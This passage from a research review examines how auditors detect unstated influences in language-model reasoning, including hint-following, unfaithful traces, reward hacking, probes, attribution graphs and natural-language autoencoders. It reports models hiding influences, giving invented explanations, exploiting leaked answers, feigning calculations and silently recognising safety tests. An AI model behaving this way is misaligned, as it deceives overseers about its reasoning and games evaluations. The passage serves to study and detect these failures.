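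One remedy is to let the second model see how the audited model behaves. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) audited models that judge which of two answers is better, starting with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. The second model rewrote the worse answer in each pair to appeal to one of these biases. When the judge picked the wrong answer, the researchers had it explain its mistake at length, and the second model looked for new biases in the explanation. One bias it found was a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information.

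The method produced between 14 and 48 accepted biases for each of seven models. Some of these are probably noise, because Lai and colleagues accepted any candidate that raised the judge's error rate, however slightly, and a feature with no effect has roughly an even chance of doing that. The accepted biases raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average, but they measured this on the same test set they had used to select the biases, which tends to inflate the figure.

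*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It generates possible reasons for the scores on 50 pairs of answers, tests them by changing the answers, and groups those that pass into six patterns. Here too, testing can rule out bad reasons but can't find one that was never proposed.

Another approach searches the outputs directly. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses an auditor model that is told only that the model under test may have a planted preference. The auditor asks very short questions, such as "Name something you like", and resets the conversation after each answer so that earlier answers can't mask a subtle bias. After 15 to 20 answers, it looks for anything that comes up far more often than chance. This can reveal a favorite brand or animal that nobody suspected. It wouldn't reveal the role of Samira Haddad's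 name, because the bank's model outputs only approvals and rejections.

### Influences that work only in combination

Some influences appear only when two or more features occur together. A bank's model might penalize an applicant for a foreign-sounding name only if she is also self-employed. Karvonen and Marks similarly found that names mattered only after they added details about the company to the prompt. Those details were the same for every applicant, so an auditor could find the effect by testing names with the company's actual prompt, but a combination of features within the application is harder to find.

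Testing one feature at a time may still detect an influence that affects only some applicants, but averaging over all applicants shrinks the measured effect. If an applicant's name changes approval rates by 20 percentage points, but only for the self-employed, who make up a tenth of applicants, the average effect is 2 points. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that their tests could reliably detect effects of about 4 to 5 points at typical sample sizes, so they might miss this one.

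The alternative is to test combinations directly, but their number grows quickly. With 100 features there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs and 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 triples. The next table shows what testing them on one model would require, with 2,500 loan applications, two versions of each, and no early stopping. The costs are based on the average price of a response in Arcuschin and colleagues' study. The last column shows how unevenly 240 flips would have to split to pass the corrected threshold.

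| What the auditor tests | Number of tests | Responses needed | Cost of responses | Split needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 100 | 500,000 | $770 | 147 to 93 |
| Pairs | 4,950 | 24.75 million | $38,000 | 155 to 85 |
| Triples | 161,700 | 808.5 million | $1.2 million | 160 to 80 |

Testing all the triples adds only a small statistical penalty, requiring 13 more flips in the larger group than testing single features does. An exhaustive search is impractical because of the compute needed to run the model. The table also covers only features that someone has already listed.

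### Asking the audited model

It takes less work to ask the model what influenced it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found some evidence in *Self-Interpretability* that models can answer accurately. They trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 characters, such as choosing a condo for Macbeth, according to random weights on five attributes. Then they asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute. Its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights estimated from its choices. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlation rose to 0.74.

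Plunkett and colleagues suggest that such reports could give researchers hypotheses to test. But the question listed the five attributes, so the model only had to rate them, whereas an auditor needs the model to come up with the list.

Models do worse when they have to decide what to change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to edit an input to flip their own decision. Without constraints on the edit, they tended to make changes large enough to flip it trivially. A model that rejected Samira Haddad might answer that it would approve her if she had twice the income, no debts and a perfect payment record. That is probably true, but it doesn't help an auditor find out what led to the rejection.

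Models seem much more likely to disclose an influence when asked about it. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. In 20.7% of 1,908 trials, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace. Mehta then asked whether the model had noticed "any hints, suggested answers, or metadata in the question" and whether they had influenced its reasoning. In 99.4% of trials, the model reported noticing the hint.

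The models' answers don't establish that they saw the hints and deliberately left them out, as Mehta concludes. The original question was still part of the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by looking for it when asked. Mehta acknowledges that the wording of the follow-up question may also have encouraged a yes. The follow-up question also supplied the candidate influence, and an auditor who already suspects hints can remove them and run the model again.

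An admission also doesn't prove that the hint influenced the answer. On a question about what GDP stands for, a tag marked a wrong answer as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still answered correctly, and its trace didn't mention the tag. It later said that it had noticed the tag and disregarded it.

The results look quite different for cases where the model did follow the hint. Mehta counted 382 of these in which the trace didn't acknowledge the hint. When asked, the model admitted it in 65 and denied it in 317. That many denials are consistent with the 99.4% only if "denied" means that the model admitted noticing the hint but denied being influenced by it, and Mehta doesn't say whether it does. If so, models admitted the influence in only 17% of the cases where an admission would have been most useful.

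The study also doesn't establish how often the follow-up question produces false admissions, because Mehta never asked it about questions without hints. In a separate test, he told models in advance to check for hints and gave them 220 questions that had none. They reported hints in 68.2% of their responses. For example, when asked to name the largest mammal, Claude Opus 4 treated the presence of "Blue Whale" among the options as an implicit suggestion. But the 68.2% may be too high, because Mehta generally detected acknowledgments by searching for words such as "hint", which would also match "I see no hints".

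Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked questions that didn't reveal the influence. They had three models list things such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where the models almost always included one particular item, in this case Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace as though the model had written it, a technique they call Thought Injection. The sentence gave a reason for leaving the item out. One version was plausible, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and the other was an extreme statement of hatred for humans. The item then appeared in 7–44% of the lists, down from over 99%.

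Next they asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" The models gave the inserted reason in these shares of their replies:

| Model | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |

These rates are probably too low. Hao and colleagues counted a reply as a disclosure only if it restated the reason and presented it as the model's own. They also appear to have asked the question after every response with an inserted sentence, including those that still listed the item and so had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of its lists when the reason was plausible. If all its disclosures came from the other 56.4%, the disclosure rate among those lists would be 63%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%.

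Unlike in the other cases, the reason was in the trace, where an auditor could have read it. The experiment shows that a model's later explanation can omit a reason that its own trace contains. The models usually gave another reason instead, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Asking a model to explain itself can therefore add a false reason to the original omission. An auditor can still test the answer as a candidate, but it may lead them away from the real influence.

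## Can a test show that something is missing without naming it?

The methods described so far can test for an influence only after someone has thought of it. A few other tests look for a mismatch between a model's traces and its behavior, which can appear even if nobody has guessed the cause. An auditor can learn from these tests that a trace left something out, but not what it left out.

### The same answer to opposite questions

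Suppose a model answers No when asked whether a river lies south of a salt flat, and No again when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. If their latitudes clearly differ, one answer must be wrong, so the two reasoning traces can't both be sound. Before the loan study, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models on 4,834 such pairs, with no hints added, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*.

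The questions compared facts such as film release dates, book lengths and the positions of places. The method requires the two answers to contradict each other, so the researchers checked each value against at least two web sources, dropped near ties, and had a model discard ambiguous questions. Each model answered each question 10 times.

A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and a general lean toward Yes or No could explain the difference. That is, the model had to favor one answer across all questions of that type, and that answer had to be wrong for the question it did worse on.

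One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India, at about 23° north, and the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, at about 24° south. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered No in 198 of 200 responses. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200. For the first question, the model compared the two latitudes in its traces. For the second, it argued in many traces that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Someone who saw only the second trace might find this argument odd, but would need the first to see that the model adopted this standard only when it led to No. Neither trace mentions a bias towards No.

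These are some of the rates:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| QwQ-32B | 4.50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning allowed | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning allowed | 0.04% |

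Extended reasoning lowered Claude's rate, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than its ordinary one. But QwQ-32B, which is also trained to reason at length, did worse than several models that aren't. Claude's 0.04% is partly due to declining to answer, since a model that doesn't answer can't contradict itself. With a short reasoning limit, it gave at least one response without a clear Yes or No on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% when it could reason for longer.

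The researchers retested the flagged pairs of eight models with low rates, collecting 100 responses per question, and on average 76% of the pairs still met the criteria. This suggests that about a quarter of those models' flagged pairs were flukes. The retest doesn't show how many pairs the first round missed, because it covered only the flagged ones. The criteria also exclude contradictions that go against a model's general lean, so models probably contradict themselves more often than the table shows.

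An earlier version of the paper reported higher rates, partly because some of its questions were ambiguous. Some still are. For example, sources give the area of the city of Mérida as either 27 or 59 square kilometers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually answered Yes both when asked whether Mérida was smaller than the city of Pavlohrad and when asked the reverse. The model may have chosen whichever boundary supported a Yes, but the two answers don't strictly contradict each other.

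### What tilted the answers?

Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that a model often leans towards Yes or No on a type of question and then builds an argument to fit. They also consider the alternative that the order of the names affects which facts the model recalls, and that those facts lead it to the answer. In that case, the reasoning in the trace would be genuine but would omit why the model recalled those facts.

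One of their examples favors the first explanation. When asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered Yes 25 times out of 25. When asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*, it answered Yes 23 times out of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it gave *Puratchikkaaran* an earlier date (such as 1990) for the first question and a later one (such as 2013) for the second. When the researchers asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model either replied that it had no specific information or gave dates ranging from 1987 to 2014. It probably had no date to recall, in which case the order of the names can't have made it recall the wrong one.

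Even here, the pair doesn't show which failure occurred. The model may have invented a date and then reasoned from it, in which case the step is false but the model did use it. Or it may have settled on Yes first and invented a date to match. The trace would then misrepresent how the model reached its answer and omit its bias towards Yes.

However, the method can reveal influences that nobody expected. According to the paper's list of author contributions, the bias towards answering Yes to both questions, or No to both, was more prominent than the biases the team had originally hypothesized.

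### A right answer from a bad argument

A single trace can also reveal a mismatch if the model gets a hard question right through a step that plainly doesn't follow. The answer may then have come from something that isn't in the trace. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such steps in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive integer n for which certain equations have a solution. It showed that n = 1 works, tried a single example for n = 2, and then gave the correct answer, n = 1, claiming that "careful examination" had ruled out every larger number.

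The researchers had a model screen each step, then reviewed the flagged ones themselves. They found shortcuts of this kind in 13 of Claude's 69 correct solutions without extended reasoning and in 5 of 114 with it. Claude called a step clearly illogical in every solution where it had taken such a shortcut without extended reasoning, when asked to judge that solution in a separate conversation.

Here the model reached the right answer despite a gap in its argument, which is evidence that the argument leaves out a cause of the answer. That cause could be a memorized solution, a sense of what such answers usually look like, or luck. The researchers had tried to exclude problems with easily guessed answers, but n = 1 is easy to guess.

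### Moving a trace to a clean prompt

Zaman and Srivastava measured a hint's indirect effect by moving whole traces to a prompt without the hint. Macar and colleagues moved traces one piece at a time, which shows where in the trace the hint's influence builds up.

Researchers asked a 14-billion-parameter model each exam question 100 times with a remark that a professor favored a certain wrong answer, and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the remark made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose one reasoning trace that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the remark. They cut the trace after each sentence in turn, added the text before the cut to the question without the remark, and sampled 100 continuations from each cut.

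The share of continuations giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually as more of the trace was transplanted, without jumping at any one sentence. Paul B, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, illustrate this with a trace of 30 sentences. The model might give the hinted answer 10% of the time with no transplanted text, and 30% of the time with the first eight sentences. Those eight sentences would then have raised the share by 20 percentage points.

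In nudged reasoning, a hint can slightly bias each choice a model makes about which fact to bring up, how to put it and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which these models often write before rechecking something, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. Paul B and colleagues argue that the model need not be hiding anything, because traces mostly contain text that helps the model reach an answer, such as intermediate results, and repeating a hint usually doesn't help. Macar and colleagues add that it may be difficult to find a single lie in such a trace, because the whole trace is slightly skewed.

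The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer. A trace that reached the same answer without a hint would probably show a similar rise. The evidence for the hint's influence is that the model gave this answer more often when the hint was present. Paul B and colleagues also report that the sentences with the largest effects tended to be ones the hint had made more likely.

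Names on résumés can nudge a model in the same way. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge applicants for an IT job, changing only the name. Traces for Black women and white men differed in how often they contained certain kinds of sentence, and these differences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average. That figure may be too high, because in some of these sentences the model may only be stating a decision it had already reached. But the result suggests that a name can affect the decision largely through ordinary remarks, such as that the applicant is too senior for the role.

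### What an auditor could do without knowing the hint

Macar and colleagues knew which remark to delete. An auditor who doesn't know this could remove all the emails, notes and search results from a prompt at once and check whether the answer changes. If it does, something in that material influenced it, and the auditor could look for it by restoring half the material at a time. This works only if the answer shouldn't depend on the removed material and the influence is in the prompt. In preliminary experiments, Paul B and colleagues trained a model to answer B whenever a question contained the word "government", and found that it could write traces justifying that answer. Removing the material around the question would not remove this influence, so the auditor would have to reword the question itself.

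A transplanted trace may also fail to carry the influence. Zaman and Srivastava extended their mediation analysis to Qwen-3-32B and found that traces written when the question's metadata contained a hidden answer made that answer less likely after the metadata was removed. The hint must have worked mainly through something other than the trace, so a transplant would have misled the auditor.

Reading the traces more carefully is unlikely to help much. Paul B and colleagues informally asked other models to find the flaw in hinted traces. Weaker models consistently found none, and stronger ones often accepted the flawed logic even though they could easily answer the question themselves. An auditor might therefore learn more by having a strong model answer the question independently than by having it review the trace. If its answer differed from the trace's, something would have gone wrong, though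 it could be an ordinary mistake.

A classifier trained on word counts could tell hinted traces from unhinted ones with 65–75% accuracy, partly because the hinted traces contained fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe". That accuracy is too low to establish whether any single trace was hinted, and an easy question might also produce a trace with few such words.

### Answering before the reasoning is finished

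Researchers usually cut a trace short to test whether its steps matter, but doing so can also expose a shortcut that the trace doesn't mention. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (*Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, 2025) applied this to reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training scores answers instead of doing the task. They reasoned that a shortcut usually takes less work than the task, so a model using one should be able to give a rewarded answer even when its trace is cut off early.

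The researchers trained models on math and coding problems with deliberate flaws. In one version of the math task, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grading program accepted any negative number.

One problem asked how many ways a student can arrange seven books under certain conditions. The model's trace ended with "2! * 2! * 3! * 4 = 48". The product is 96, but the leaked answer was 48. A reader who checked the arithmetic would find the error without learning where the 48 came from.

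The method, called TRACE, cuts a trace at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward. Here are two invented traces:

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, shortcut | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average reward, honest solution | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The score is the area under the line joining these points, which is 0.95 for the shortcut and 0.35 for the honest solution. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the same model's average before training. Lanham and colleagues' truncation test checks whether the answer stays the same, whereas TRACE checks whether the answer earns the reward. The difference matters for the negative-number flaw, because a model might give a different negative number at each cut and be rewarded every time.

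Wang and colleagues report results as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most of the shortcuts and most of its flags are correct. They established which responses used the leaked answer by replacing it with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. On math, TRACE scored close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that read the traces. On coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. The coding result is less impressive than it looks in this comparison, because a detector that flagged every response would score 0.67 if half of the responses used a shortcut.

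TRACE did less well in a later test. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reported F1 scores of about 0.6 for TRACE on coding and logic questions, and at most 0.53 on math early in training, before the shortcut had become dominant. Wang, Pham and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the two papers share an author, so they probably ran TRACE correctly. When they used it to select math responses that looked honest, only 71% passed the check with a wrong hint. TRACE seems to work best once a model relies heavily on the shortcut, which is late to intervene.

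### When an early answer is innocent

A model may answer early because the question is easy. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), removing the trace changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. TRACE therefore depends on using the untrained model's score as a threshold. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the scores of honestly trained models stayed flat or fell, which supports this choice. But the threshold will be too high if the model already used the shortcut before training.

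Multiple-choice questions are also a problem, because a model can guess the answer and write the reasoning afterwards. A model that keeps writing long after it has solved the problem will score higher even if it took no shortcut. One small model trained on a flawed coding task stopped writing a trace at all, which left nothing to cut. Wang and colleagues also expect that penalizing high scores during training would teach a model to use the shortcut only at the end of its trace, though they didn't test this.

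TRACE also misses nudged reasoning. In the shopkeeper example, the model picks the roof if it has to answer before comparing the daily losses. So even if choosing the till earned a reward, TRACE would give this trace a low score, as it would an honest solution.

### From detecting to identifying

Wang and colleagues also tried to discover the shortcut itself. They sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score alone and had a language model compare the groups. It correctly identified the answers disguised as problem numbers. It didn't identify them when the responses had been sorted by a model that read the traces. The scores did separate the right responses, but the researchers had supplied much of the candidate explanation by stating in the instructions that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning" of the question.

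Each of these tests replaces the candidate with something else that the investigator must have:

| Test | What it needs | What it leaves unidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory pair | Two questions that can't have the same answer | What tilted the answers |
| Right answer from a bad argument | A known answer and a reliable check of each step | Where the answer came from |
| Transplanted trace | A prompt without the influence | Which part of the removed material mattered |
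| Early truncation | A reward signal and the model from before training | Which shortcut the model used |

None of these tests would be likely to reveal the role of Samira Haddad's name. An auditor could ask the bank's model whether to approve her loan and then whether to reject it, but a model biased against her name would answer No and then Yes, which is consistent. To make a clean prompt, the auditor would have to decide which parts of her application to remove, and so would need a candidate for the missing factor. Early truncation needs a program that can score the decision, and the bank doesn't have one. A model might also reject her early in its trace simply because she missed two payments.

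## What does looking inside the model add for each failure?

The methods described so far change a model's input or its text and observe what it writes next. Researchers who have a model's parameters can also examine its activations while it works. This is simplest when the model may have stated a false step. If it writes that it carried the 1 in an addition, an investigator can check the activations for a carried 1. For an omission, the investigator has no claim to check against the thousands of activation values at each position in the text.

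### Reading an answer before the model writes it

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model's behavior from its activations. To build one, researchers might record activations from thousands of multiple-choice traces, label each recording with the option the model eventually chose, and train the probe to predict the label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers can apply the trained probe at any point in a new trace, or before the trace begins.

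In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso used linear probes to predict the model's answer just before the trace began. They concluded that models trained to follow instructions often decide on an answer before they write any reasoning.

Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes did little better than guessing throughout long traces, probably because no single position reliably carries the answer. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position, worked much better. The researchers compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same partial trace and could reply that the text didn't yet indicate an answer. The contrast between easy and hard questions was largest for DeepSeek-R1. The rates at which the probe's and Gemini's accuracy rose over the trace differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU, but by only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond,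 a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

In one R1 trace, about a historical term, the probe's confidence in answer B was above 90% as soon as the question ended. The model then wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe's top answer changed around when the model noted a difference between versions 2 and 3.

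An edit test would probably classify most of the history trace as idle. The probe suggests that the remark about recalling the term is also misleading, since the model seems to have recalled it already. But a probe can only show that the activations contain information about the answer, which may be a strong leaning that later steps could still have overturned. Boppana and colleagues partly addressed this by making the model answer early. Its forced answers also matched its final ones long before Gemini could identify the answer from the text, so the model could at least use the information when made to answer.

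Boppana and colleagues also found that steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization made up 2.0% of the steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. They take this as a sign that such steps are genuine. That may be true on average, but a "wait" in one of the confident traces could still express a doubt that is absent from the model's activations. Timing doesn't settle whether a particular step is genuine either. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe's prediction, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond.

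*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports a similar mismatch across nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. An estimate from the model's activations of whether it had committed to an answer agreed with the text on only 61.9% of steps. In the most common mismatch, "confabulated continuation", the model keeps writing out reasoning after it has committed. If the commitment is real, those late steps should have little effect on the answer. The researchers checked their estimate partly by removing the corresponding pattern from the activations, which gives stronger evidence than prediction alone.

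### Tracing a calculation

A probe can detect that a model has an answer, but not how the model reached it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to trace calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million features, only a small number of which are active at once. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as Texas. For a given prompt and output word, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the resulting diagram included a path from Dallas to Texas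 to Austin.

Because the replacement model only approximates the original, such a diagram is a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers changed features in the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude completed the sentence with "Sacramento".

They also asked Claude for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph showed a different method. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorized table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95.

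Claude's account describes a valid way to add the numbers, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal that Claude used a different method. An edit test wouldn't help either, because Claude wrote the account after answering. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

Three further examples involve reasoning written before the answer. In one, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph confirmed that it had used the square root of 64, as it had written in its trace. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation, although Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method could have missed one.

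In the last example, Claude had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph traced this figure to the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, which suggests that Claude had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for either number made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one. The same change had no effect in the square root example, where Claude always got 8.

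If the angle is in radians, its cosine is about 0.76, so a reader with a calculator could tell that the step is wrong, but not where the 0.8 came from. Varying the user's answer would be enough to show that it influenced Claude. The graph also shows the specific step where the influence entered and how Claude disguised it as a calculation.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had a clear guess about what they would find in the cosine examples. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because the method takes attention patterns as given. It is therefore risky to call a step false just because the graph has no path for it. The addition example is more convincing because its graph also shows a different method that produces the right answer.

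### Turning activations into text

An investigator looking for an omission could build an attribution graph backwards from the answer and hope to find an unexpected influence, but would have to interpret many features without knowing which ones matter. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues described a method that describes a model's activations in ordinary prose (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the English description replaces the set of features that researchers would otherwise have to label by inspection.

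A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations from one position in a text and writes a short description of them. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original activations. The researchers train the two together, rewarding the verbalizer when its description leads to a close match. They measure success as

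fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't reward readable or truthful descriptions. In some early experiments, the verbalizer produced garbled text even as the score rose. The researchers solved this by first training both parts on summaries that Claude had written of the text up to each position. To check whether the wording carried hidden information, they also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

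One case shows how the method can suggest a cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a message written entirely in English. In one conversation, it replied in Russian. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples.

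The reply was in Russian, which already gave the researchers a large clue. From the descriptions, they also learned that the model seemed to represent the user as a native Russian speaker very early on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it is hard to imagine a question that would have led them to this finding.

### Unstated awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a safety test without mentioning it. A model may behave better because it thinks it is being tested. If it does, not mentioning that suspicion is an omission.

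They took 50 random positions from each response and generated a description for each. A grading model then checked whether any description referred to a test. A single reference was enough to flag the whole transcript. Two of the researchers labeled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives rates for two of the tests and for ordinary conversations, while the paper gives the rate for coding sessions:

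| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's own sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Conversations on Claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the destructive-coding transcripts, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Overall, the rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

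Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion. They compared activations from a prompt stating that the model was being tested with those from a similar prompt that didn't, and used the difference to push the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. Pushing it towards awareness raised the rate of flagged transcripts on all six tests they tried, and pushing it away lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

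Rewriting the prompt is the better check. Pushing the activations towards "being tested" and then reading "being tested" from them shows that the verbalizer responds to that pattern, but not that it was right about the unaltered transcripts. Rewriting is also imperfect, because a verbalizer that only described the style of the text would also mention tests less often once the prompt stopped looking like an exam. The grader's instructions reduce this problem by excluding descriptions of a task's format.

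The rates depend heavily on the method. If the verbalizer mentioned a test by mistake at one position in 1,000, checking 50 positions would flag about 5% of transcripts. That is close to the rate for Claude Code, where both flagged sessions were about designing tests. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In the blackmail scenario with Kyle Johnson, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged. The remark took up a small part of a long response, and even descriptions of neighboring positions didn't mention it.

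Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions. Used this way, the rates are fairly strong evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized tests without writing that it had, but they don't establish whether this changed its behavior.

### Descriptions can be invented

The verbalizer often makes false claims about the text. When it described a poem about a carrot, for instance, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. An investigator can catch this error by reading the prompt, but can't check a claim about what the model was considering in this way.

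Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often accurate than names and quotations, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighboring positions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. However, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with further training the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behavior but also contained more unsupported details.

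The training reward helps explain why. A description can get a high reward with some details wrong, as long as it distinguishes one activation from others. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations. A scoring model ranked the true description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the true description above fluent copies with one, two or four claims falsified in only 56–64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that any particular claim in a description is true.

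The descriptions do contain real information, however, including some that the model doesn't give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)*, the small model Qwen3-8B had to identify hidden attributes of texts, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 ways the researchers asked, the model did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. A bank's model might similarly infer an applicant's native language from a cover letter without mentioning it. The inference would matter to an auditor only if it affected the decision.

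### Asking the activations a question

An activation oracle is a model that takes another model's activations and a question about them, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer. For example, they might instruct a model to discuss quantum mechanics, record its activations, and train the oracle to identify the topic from them.

An oracle is convenient for checking a stated step. If a trace cites an applicant's debts, an investigator can ask the oracle whether the model was considering them. To check for an omission, the investigator has to suggest the influence in the question, which is also a drawback of asking the model itself a follow-up question.

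The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewording could change their scores by 10% in either direction. One rewording replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" An oracle may guess a plausible answer from the wording of the second question without using the activations. In another case, an oracle asked to explain a response about bypassing electronic locks invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names. The researchers note that they used a single, narrow set of training questions, which probably made both problems worse.

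A natural language autoencoder avoids leading questions, but it can still miss concepts that the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models. This goal led to odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. When an autoencoder read activations from just before the middle of the network, its descriptions included reward-model bias. Another autoencoder, which read activations from two-thirds of the way through, produced descriptions that included particular habits but not reward-model bias. An auditor who had used only the later activations could have concluded that the model had no such goal. If a concept is missing from the descriptions, that is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using it.

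### Does the information affect the answer?

To show that information in a model's activations affected its answer, researchers have to intervene on that information. Finding it there isn't enough, because a model that reads a loan application will represent the applicant's name whether or not the name affects its answer.

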